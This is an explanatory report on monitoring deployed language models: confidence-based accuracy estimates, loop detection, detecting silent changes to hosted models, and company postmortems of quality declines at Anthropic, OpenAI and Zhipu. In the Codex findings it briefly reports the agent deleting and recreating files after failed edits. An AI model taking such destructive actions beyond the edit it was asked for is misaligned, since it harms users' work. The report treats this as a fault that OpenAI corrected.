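Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the requests beyond a cut-off, often did better with a single feature. The researchers tried 17 versions, one for each feature. The table gives median errors in percentage points over the nine models. Its first column of results covers all 385 possible choices of one to four training sets.

| Method | All training sets | Easy and hard | Medium |
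|---|---|---|---|
| ATC with maximum entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| ATC with the sum of −ln p | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Entropy Sentinel | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| ATC with mean entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| ATC with the mean of −ln p | 17 | 15 | 22 |

ATC on maximum entropy is therefore the method to try first for questions with right and wrong answers. The mean of −ln p, the length-corrected confidence that operators commonly use, was one of the worst choices. Unlike ATC, which needs answers labelled right or wrong, Entropy Sentinel can also learn from grades on a scale.

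### Why averages can be accurate when single scores are poor

Suppose the shop's model answers 80% of delivery questions and 50% of refund questions correctly, and an estimator gives every delivery reply a score of 0.80 and every refund reply 0.50. Within each slice, the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their average equals the model's accuracy.

A score of 0.80 never equals the outcome for a single reply, which is either correct (1) or incorrect (0). The score is 0.20 too low for the four in five replies that are correct and 0.80 too high for the fifth, so the errors cancel out on average. The actual share of correct replies still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of two percentage points for 400 delivery questions.

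Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that how well the scores separated right from wrong answers explained only 0.5% of the variation in slice errors with the easy and hard training sets, and 9.7% with the medium ones. Some estimates were accurate even though the individual scores were hardly better than guessing.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from reply to reply. If a shift makes every score ten points too high, the average over a million replies is still ten points too high. The operator also shouldn't use the scores to decide which replies to send customers without a human check, since that requires telling good replies from bad ones.

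### The test on judged conversations

Most of the shop's replies can't be marked simply right or wrong, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested Entropy Sentinel on WildBench, a collection of real users' requests in 11 categories, including creative writing. The nine models wrote replies, and GPT-5.4 mini graded them from 1 to 10. For each category, they trained a random forest on the grades from the other ten and used it to predict the grade in that category.

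| Model | Correlation with the judge | 95% interval | Correlation using reply length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 | −0.14 |
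| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 | 0.11 |

The link between entropy and grades held for only four of the nine models. For the other five, the intervals include zero, so chance could explain the correlations. Good results on maths and science didn't carry over. Ministral 3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 on those subjects but a slightly negative one here. The researchers don't know why the models differ, so an operator has to grade some replies from each new model before relying on its entropy.

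Where the link held, the method was also good at identifying the worst categories. For Llama, the four categories with the lowest grades also had the four lowest predictions. Reply length doesn't explain the results, because adding it to the features hardly changed the correlations.

For those four models, the categories with higher average entropy received higher grades, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.94. On the maths and science questions, however, higher entropy usually went with wrong answers. The difference may arise because a story has many more good next words than a calculation does. An operator who assumed from the maths and science results that high entropy means poor quality would have ranked the categories in almost the reverse order.

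The test has other limits for monitoring. The researchers adjusted each prediction for the average of its training categories, so the results concern relative grades, not absolute ones. They also compared different kinds of request at a single point in time and did not test whether rising entropy within one category signals falling quality. Changes in sampling settings or prompt wording can also shift entropy, so they advise retraining the forest whenever the serving setup changes.

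### A model that confidently repeats itself

Language models sometimes get stuck and write the same phrase over and over. In July 2026, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, argued that a monitor based on token log probability can't reveal this. They considered a monitor that compares each token's log probability with its expected value. If the model samples token w from probabilities with entropy H, the expected value of ln p(w) is −H, so the difference is

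D = ln p(w) + H.

D averages zero whether the reply is right or wrong, so its running total is a martingale, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. In a loop, the model is nearly certain of each next token, so D is close to zero at every step and the total hardly changes, however long the loop lasts. For example, if the next token has a probability of 0.999 and one alternative has the rest, then ln p(w) is −0.001, H is 0.008 and D is 0.007.

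The proof applies to this combination of log probability and entropy. A plain average of log probabilities does react to a loop, but it rises, so an alarm set only for falls in confidence would miss the loop. An alarm for rises might catch it, but might also go off when the model correctly recites the shop's standard returns policy. Counting repeated phrases is a more direct way to detect loops. Ettifouri and colleagues combined such a count with entropy and fed the result into a detector based on CUSUM.

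The researchers tested the argument on constructed token streams, 100 for each of four patterns. The log-probability monitor raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams and only 42% of confident loops. The new detector caught every loop without a false alarm on healthy streams. Because the researchers built the loops from exact repetitions and the new detector measures exact repetition, the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well the detector works in production.

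Real loops were rare in tests that gave a small reasoning model 100 school maths problems. Only one reply contained a severe loop when the model's parameters were stored in 4 bits, and none did at 16 bits. More often, the model reached its 2,048-token limit before finishing, which accounted for up to 49% of the 4-bit version's wrong answers. An operator can detect this without using probabilities by recording whether each reply finished or reached the limit.

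### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

If the shop rents its model, a fall in confidence may come from its customers or from an update by the provider. The shop can separate the two by regularly sending the provider a fixed prompt. Log probability tracking does this with the single letter "x" and requests only one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method uses a permutation test:

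1. Collect N replies from an earlier period and N from a recent one.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from one reply, give it the lowest log probability in that reply.
3. Calculate each token's average log probability in the earlier period, aᵢ, and in the recent one, bᵢ.
4. Calculate the average distance over all n tokens: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.
5. Shuffle the 2N replies into two new groups many times and recalculate S each time to get a p-value.

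Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.10 last week and −0.62, −1.00 and −2.25 today. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15, so their mean, S, is 0.16. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has very probably changed.

The researchers compared log probability tracking with two methods that use only text. They tested 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, which they had made by fine-tuning, removing parameters or adding random noise, and drew ten replies per prompt from each version. The detection score is the chance that a changed model gives a larger distance than an unchanged one. The costs are for one reply to every prompt each hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

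| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two scores overlap, so log probability tracking's advantage over the algebra test in overall detection is uncertain. The difference in cost is clear, and log probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's parameters, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% and model equality testing 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which alters a model very little.

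The low cost is based on sending one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. A customer who wants a faster answer can send all ten at once.

### Findings on 189 live endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24. To avoid false alarms on noisy endpoints, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

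They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the parameters are public. They detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The strict thresholds would have excluded many small changes, so the true number may be higher.

The researchers had no independent record of what the providers did. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

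A service can change even if its test results stay the same. A provider could shorten replies at busy times without affecting the first token, or recognise the test prompt and return a stored answer. Providers can also block cheap tests by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### When the service returns only text

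Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a method that needs no log probabilities and is almost as sensitive as one that does. It uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the model's first choice. At a very low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and alter its output.

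Suppose two tokens each have a score of 5.00, so each appears half the time. An update then raises one score to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, a change that would take a huge number of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If the scores had been 5.00 and 4.00, the same update would have had no visible effect at the lower temperature, because the first token would have been chosen every time both before and after it.

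To find such prompts, the customer sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Exact ties for the most likely first token should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding and small variations between runs make them common enough to find. The customer then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check uses only three replies per prompt.

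Three replies to one prompt are not enough to tell whether the tie between two tokens still holds, because even if it does, all three replies will be the same token one time in four. With five independent prompts, the chance of this happening on every prompt is about one in a thousand, so the method averages the distance between old and new replies over the prompts.

On altered versions of nine open-weight models, it achieved a detection score of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

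The researchers searched for ties on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. They couldn't use the method on two other endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of these in its public changelog. The provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two other changes may have been similar replacements.

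### Why a detected change need not be a loss of quality

Both methods test whether a model's outputs have changed, but not whether they have become worse. The distance S adds up absolute differences, so it has the same value for an improvement and a deterioration of the same size. Log probability tracking also can't distinguish a change of model from a change in the hardware or software running it.

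One of the 37 suspected changes was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. Such alarms are more likely because the methods are sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, even if no customer would notice any difference in the replies.

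If the shop's average confidence falls on the same day as the test prompt reveals a change, the provider's update is a likely cause. The shop should then run stored messages with known good answers through the new version and compare the results with those from before. If quality has not dropped, the shop can keep the new version, but it needs a new reference sample because the old confidence levels came from the previous version.

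## What did companies find when their deployed models got worse?

Customers who detect a change in a hosted model can rarely find out what caused it, but two reports by Anthropic and one by OpenAI describe what the companies' engineers found when they investigated. In all three cases, users complained before the company's own measurements showed a problem.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, so the company began investigating. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the serving system that overlapped in time.

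The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. From August 5, the routing software sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers by mistake, which gave worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

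A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. But their messages were not independent. The software usually sent follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing.

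Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4. The fix reached all of its own services and Google's cloud by September 16, but Anthropic was still rolling it out to Amazon's cloud when the report came out. Misrouting had been less common on these two clouds than on Anthropic's own services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

On August 25, Anthropic also introduced a wrong setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally caused these servers to give a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic has since added a test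 for unexpected characters to its release process.

### How the most likely token could vanish

The third fault sometimes removed the most likely token. Claude picks each token at random from a set of the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. Suppose the shop's model has written "You can return it within" and gives "30" a probability of 0.90, "14" a probability of 0.06 and "60" the remaining 0.04. If a fault drops "30", the other two share all the probability, so the model writes "14" 60% of the time and "60" 40% of the time.

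Anthropic had seen something similar in December 2024. At a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, the TPU servers occasionally dropped that token. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the chips work natively with 32-bit ones. To save time, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits. Because of the difference in rounding, the token with the highest probability could then differ between steps.

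A simplified example shows how this can make a token disappear. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can only store multiples of about 0.002, so a probability of 0.4010 becomes 0.4004. If one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010 and another then searches the 16-bit list for a token with at least that probability, the search finds none.

Anthropic's engineers first added a workaround for a rounding problem. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the k most likely tokens. Engineers accept that this operation may make mistakes among the least likely of those tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

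The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so one successful replay didn't rule out the fault. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It then noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that the same fault could explain, and undid the change on that model on September 12. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution. It also switched to an exact version of top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

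### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and gives the new version to a small group. None of these checks revealed the decline. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that makes a syntax error may see the error message, correct the line, and still pass the test.

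Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations. If a model normally gets 80% of a 500-question benchmark right, the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points even if every misrouted answer were wrong. With 16% misrouted and accuracy on those requests down to 60%, it would fall by 3.2 points, which is still less than two standard errors. Neither drop would appear unless the test questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one.

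Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it often kept engineers from examining the replies they needed to reproduce a fault. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's load balancing change, because it looked routine.

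### Codex, October 2025

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. Neither OpenAI's main product metrics nor its employees' own use showed an obvious decline, but the Codex team still investigated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a small group, freed from other duties, spent a working week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

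The team first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through the whole system, down to the hardware that had run the model. Soon they were sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as outside users so that they would encounter the same faults.

The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, with 80 more to follow. A feature flag is a switch that turns code on or off for some users without a new release. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, too many to test. Removing flags leaves fewer combinations in which a fault could go unnoticed, though it doesn't identify the fault.

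To look for patterns among users who had not complained, the team trained models to predict hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. The inputs included the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and type of subscription. If users on one kind of hardware leave more often than similar users on other hardware, that hardware may be at fault. Measuring retention requires no labels, but it is only indirect evidence of quality because people also stop for lunch, finish their work or try a rival product. The team therefore also ran tests on each type of hardware. The tests, with some support from the retention models, showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI took those machines out of service.

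The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. It found several smaller problems instead:

| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations lost detail when Codex replaced them with a summary | Performance fell with each summary, and more sessions used them | Better summaries and a warning to users |
| Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it | Users' reports | Limits on risky edits, and training for later models |
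| Codex retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Users' reports | Work on later models |
| Some replies switched language in mid-sentence | A fault in constrained sampling, which affected under 0.25% of sessions | A repair within days |

Constrained sampling limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The fault produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and one English reply about code ended in Korean. Anthropic had seen foreign words in English replies two months earlier for a different reason, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

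Tibo also lists the possible causes that the team ruled out. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that different versions had sent over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, which made no difference to performance. Tests of web search and of two months of prompt changes showed no decline either. Newer versions of the program performed as well as older ones on several tests and used about 10% fewer tokens.

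### The fault that the Codex investigation missed

One fault remained in Codex for another ten weeks. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure in version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025. When Codex started, it deleted the settings that tell other programs where to find shared software libraries, so programs it launched couldn't find their fast mathematics libraries or the software for the graphics chip. Many switched to much slower methods without reporting an error.

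The deletion happened before the main program began, so Codex had not yet started logging its activity. To reveal it, Fitch displayed the settings in an ordinary terminal, where they were present, and from within Codex, where they were missing. A mathematical test program took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11. Fitch reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that needed a graphics chip.

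Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and credited Fitch. OpenAI wrote in the message published with the fix that it had added the measure because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known security problem.

Fitch writes that OpenAI's team had investigated for weeks without finding the root cause. But this fault can't explain all the complaints, because they began about two weeks before the faulty release. The fault slowed the programs that Codex launched, not the model itself, and only on computers that relied on the deleted settings. That may be why the October tests missed it, even though they covered every version from 0.40 onwards. The team had investigated complaints about slow tasks, but found no general slowdown and attributed some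 of the delays to the model's tendency to extend its time limits.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic began investigating new complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

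On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and they minded the loss of quality more than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

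The second change, on March 26, concerned the cache, which stores text the model has already processed so that the next request is cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the cache no longer holds the conversation, and the model has to process it again. To leave less text to process, Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once each time a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the program to delete it on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind the current step could disappear.

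Claude then kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the fault in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code to review, it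 found the fault, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model before a user's request. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on April 16 Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless a task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

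During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and compared scores on a wider set of evaluations with and without each line, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after introducing it.

Ablation is simple, but detecting small effects requires large tests. If a model solves 70% of its tasks, each version of the prompt must be tested on about 1,800 tasks for a difference of three percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Fewer are enough if both versions are tested on the same tasks. Testing dozens of lines on several evaluations will also produce some apparent drops by chance. This drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, though they are closely related and were evaluated on the same test.

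Removing one line at a time can also miss lines that act together. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, and either is enough to make it skip useful steps, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Anthropic concluded that the instruction had hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

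### Users' criticism and the companies' replies

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later pointed to changes it had announced publicly. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had been less than open, saying it had documented the causes in full. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

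According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's figure of 3% is the effect of one prompt line on one evaluation, so the two figures don't conflict. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so the tests are little evidence of a decline.

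Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save it. Anthropic had already written in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In 2026 it acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the decline to the specific faults in its report. The lower effort setting is harder to reconcile with this defence, because Anthropic chose it deliberately, expecting a slight reduction in quality, and shorter reasoning also uses less computing power. Anthropic said it made the change because of long delays and users' limits, and the published evidence doesn't show whether saving computing power was also a reason.

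### How the investigations compare

| Product | Cause | Reported reach | Time from change to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days, longer on other companies' clouds |
| Claude | Corrupted output | No figure | 8 days |
| Claude | Compiler fault | No figure | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Codex | Faulty constrained sampling | Under 0.25% of sessions | Start date not given |
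| Codex | Deleted library settings | Some computers | 100 days |
| Claude Code | Lower default effort | Users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Claude Code | Deleted reasoning | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code | Prompt line | No figure | 4 days |

In both of Anthropic's cases, overlapping faults affected different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints together looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Sorting complaints by model, platform and date can help separate such causes. In August 2025, for example, the routing error affected only Sonnet 4, and the two other faults never reached Amazon's or Google's cloud.

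Most of the causes were outside the model. Anthropic traced all six of its problems to routing, settings, sampling code, the cache or the prompt. The Codex team found two problematic behaviors in the model itself, its handling of failed edits and its growing time limits, but most of the team's other findings concerned the surrounding system. Evaluating the model alone, on a clean test server, would therefore have missed many of these problems.

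The companies relied on users partly because a submitted conversation gives engineers something to inspect. OpenAI's improved feedback command linked each complaint to its hardware, and Anthropic credits users' detailed reports and reproducible examples with helping it find the 2026 faults. But complaints are an unreliable measure of how often something goes wrong. If the number of users doubles, complaints may double even though quality hasn't changed. Users can also cause a decline. In the forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one participant suggests that Codex may do worse as the documentation in a user's project grows and takes up more of the text the model has to read.

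None of the three reports mentions monitoring confidence. Anthropic's 2025 report discusses token probabilities, but only to explain how the faults worked. The Codex team lists user feedback, retention, response times and evaluations as its evidence, and Anthropic's 2026 report relies on feedback and evaluations. The reports therefore don't show whether a confidence monitor would have detected these faults sooner.

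### Later incidents

Shorter notices give much less detail. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex acknowledged on May 15, 2026 that two faults had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and said the next day that the repair was complete. On October 27, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Its first notice listed three affected services but didn't give a cause or specify whether the model's answers had become worse or only slower.

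The Chinese company Zhipu AI investigated a case in which a signal from the model's own output did help. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, describes complaints about garbled text, repetition and rare characters from its GLM-5 models. Engineers couldn't reproduce the problem under normal conditions, but it appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests when they simulated heavy traffic. The main cause was a timing error that could let the system reuse part of the memory for intermediate results before an earlier request had finished writing to it. A second fault allowed the model to read data before the data had finished loading.

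Zhipu detected bad replies with speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a language model. A fast method drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. The main model accepted few drafted tokens in garbled replies and nearly all of them in repetitive replies, which are easy to predict. Zhipu's system now stops a reply if the accepted length falls below 1.4 once the reply has passed 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rises above 0.96.

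The acceptance rate measures how well the draft matches the main model, so it is not a direct measure of confidence. But like the confidence monitors described earlier, Zhipu's system needs a lower limit to catch garbled text and an upper limit to catch loops. The upper limit could also stop a correct but predictable reply, such as a long table with nearly identical rows, and the summary includes no false alarm rate. Correcting the main memory fault reduced the rate of bad replies by more than two thirds.

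## Which tools and routines do operators use?

Operators use software to log requests, test for changes and send alerts. People still do most of the work of setting up the tests, finding causes and choosing repairs. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages in their 2026 review. Applied to the online shop, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens at the shop | Who usually does it |
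|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose the measures, the reference sample and the thresholds | Mostly people |
| Observe | Log every request | Software, after people have set it up |
| Detect | Compare the past hour with the reference sample | Software |
| Notify | Send an alert and update the charts | Software sends alerts, people read charts |
| Analyse | Find the slice and the cause | Mostly people |
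| Respond | Block a reply, restore an old version, repair data or retrain | Software for simple blocks, people for most other decisions |

The most frequently reported difficulty is tracing a fault across a system's components, which 31 of the 94 sources mention. Organisational problems, such as missing skills and unclear responsibility, appear in 30.

### Who answers an alert

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers. Six described on-call shifts, in which one engineer is responsible for a model for a week or two. The engineer opens a ticket for every incident and ends the shift with a report on the main faults and how the team fixed them.

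Four interviewees set service-level objectives, which are minimum standards such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. If the model misses its target, the team treats it as broken without debate.

Several interviewees had inherited data checks from a colleague who had left, and couldn't tell why the thresholds had been chosen. Teams should therefore record who chose each threshold, the data it was based on and what to do when the alarm goes off.

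### Which alerts should wake someone

One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one alert in years that had justified getting up at night. When false alarms are this common, people silence alerts and may miss a real fall in performance. At another company, new engineers now start by shadowing a colleague, because earlier ones panicked during their first two shifts.

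The shop can avoid much of this by paging someone (calling them at once, day or night) only for faults that can't wait. Other alerts can open a ticket for the next working day:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Average confidence below 0.82 in two successive 15-minute windows | Page |
| No requests, or no confidence values in the log | Page |
| A CUSUM alarm for a small, lasting fall | Ticket |
| A fall in one slice | Ticket, or a page if mistakes there are dangerous |
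| A shift in an input column, with steady confidence | Weekly report |

The first rule uses the earlier example, in which normal confidence is 0.88. A single 15-minute window falls below 0.82 by chance about once in eight days. If windows were independent, two in a row would do so about once in 16 years. Real windows are not fully independent, so false alarms will be more frequent. Waiting for a second window still lets the shop detect a drop to 0.74 within half an hour.

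Alerts on slices need a less urgent response because there are so many slices. If the shop ran an hourly control chart on each of 20 slices, and each chart gave a false alarm once in 31 days, the engineer on call would get a false alarm about every day and a half.

One fault can set off dozens of alerts. If a table of customer records fails to load, every column calculated from it changes at once. Operators can group these alerts by the table they depend on and send a single message. An engineer can diagnose the fault faster if that message includes the old and new averages, the number of requests, the slices that contributed most to the change and any recent releases.

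One interviewee's company uses a second model to hide the types of alert that engineers have rarely acted on. This reduces unhelpful alerts, but if engineers have been ignoring alerts about a real fault, the second model will learn to hide those too.

### Fall back, roll back, repair or retrain

The right repair depends on the cause, but the shop may have to protect its customers before it knows the cause. It can switch to a simpler model or send low-confidence messages to its staff. Five of the engineers interviewed kept older or simpler models ready as fallbacks. One accepted that the fallback would earn less money because having no model would be worse.

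| What the investigation finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A new release gives worse answers to stored messages | Roll back, which means restoring the previous version |
| A new release is less confident but equally accurate | Keep it and make a new reference sample |
| The pipeline delivers wrong values | Repair the pipeline, then recalculate the affected data |
| New customers send unfamiliar messages | Have staff answer them, label a sample and retrain |
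| The correct answers have changed | Correct the old labels and retrain |

A rollback works only if operators have kept the old model together with its data preparation code, settings and thresholds. If the new release also changed the input format, the old model may fail on the new inputs.

Engineers often add a rule instead of repairing the model. In one case, a model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. An engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings, because retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. Such rules restore service quickly, but they accumulate. Another engineer thought removing old rules was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody could predict what else would break.

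### Why retraining on faulty data makes matters worse

Retraining can make an alarm stop without removing the fault. In the earlier music-service example, a failed join raised the number of subscribers with no recorded activity from 100 to 550. Only 78 of these 550 (14%) left, compared with 60 of the original 100 (60%).

A model retrained on these data learns that inactive subscribers usually stay. It predicts that everyone will stay, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90. Both figures are close to the original 0.92, so the monitoring charts look normal again. But the retrained model identifies none of the 96 subscribers who leave, whereas the original model identified 60 before the fault.

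Repairing the join afterwards doesn't help, because the retrained model still predicts that inactive subscribers will stay. Its average confidence rises to 0.95. The service has to retrain the model on correct data or restore the original.

Shankar and colleagues found that teams usually chose their retraining schedule without knowing how it affected the model's predictions. They warn that a team that retrains every hour but validates its data less often may train on corrupt data. An operator should therefore pause automatic retraining whenever a data alert is open, and exclude data from the affected period until someone has checked it.

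### Staged release

In a staged release, a new model reaches more users only after it has passed checks on fewer. Ten of the 18 engineers described this practice, with one to four stages before full release. Common stages include:

1. **Offline test.** Engineers run the model on stored requests, including past failures.
2. **Shadow.** The new model processes live requests, but users see only the old model's answers.
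3. **Canary.** A small share of users get the new model's answers.
4. **Full release.** Everyone gets them.

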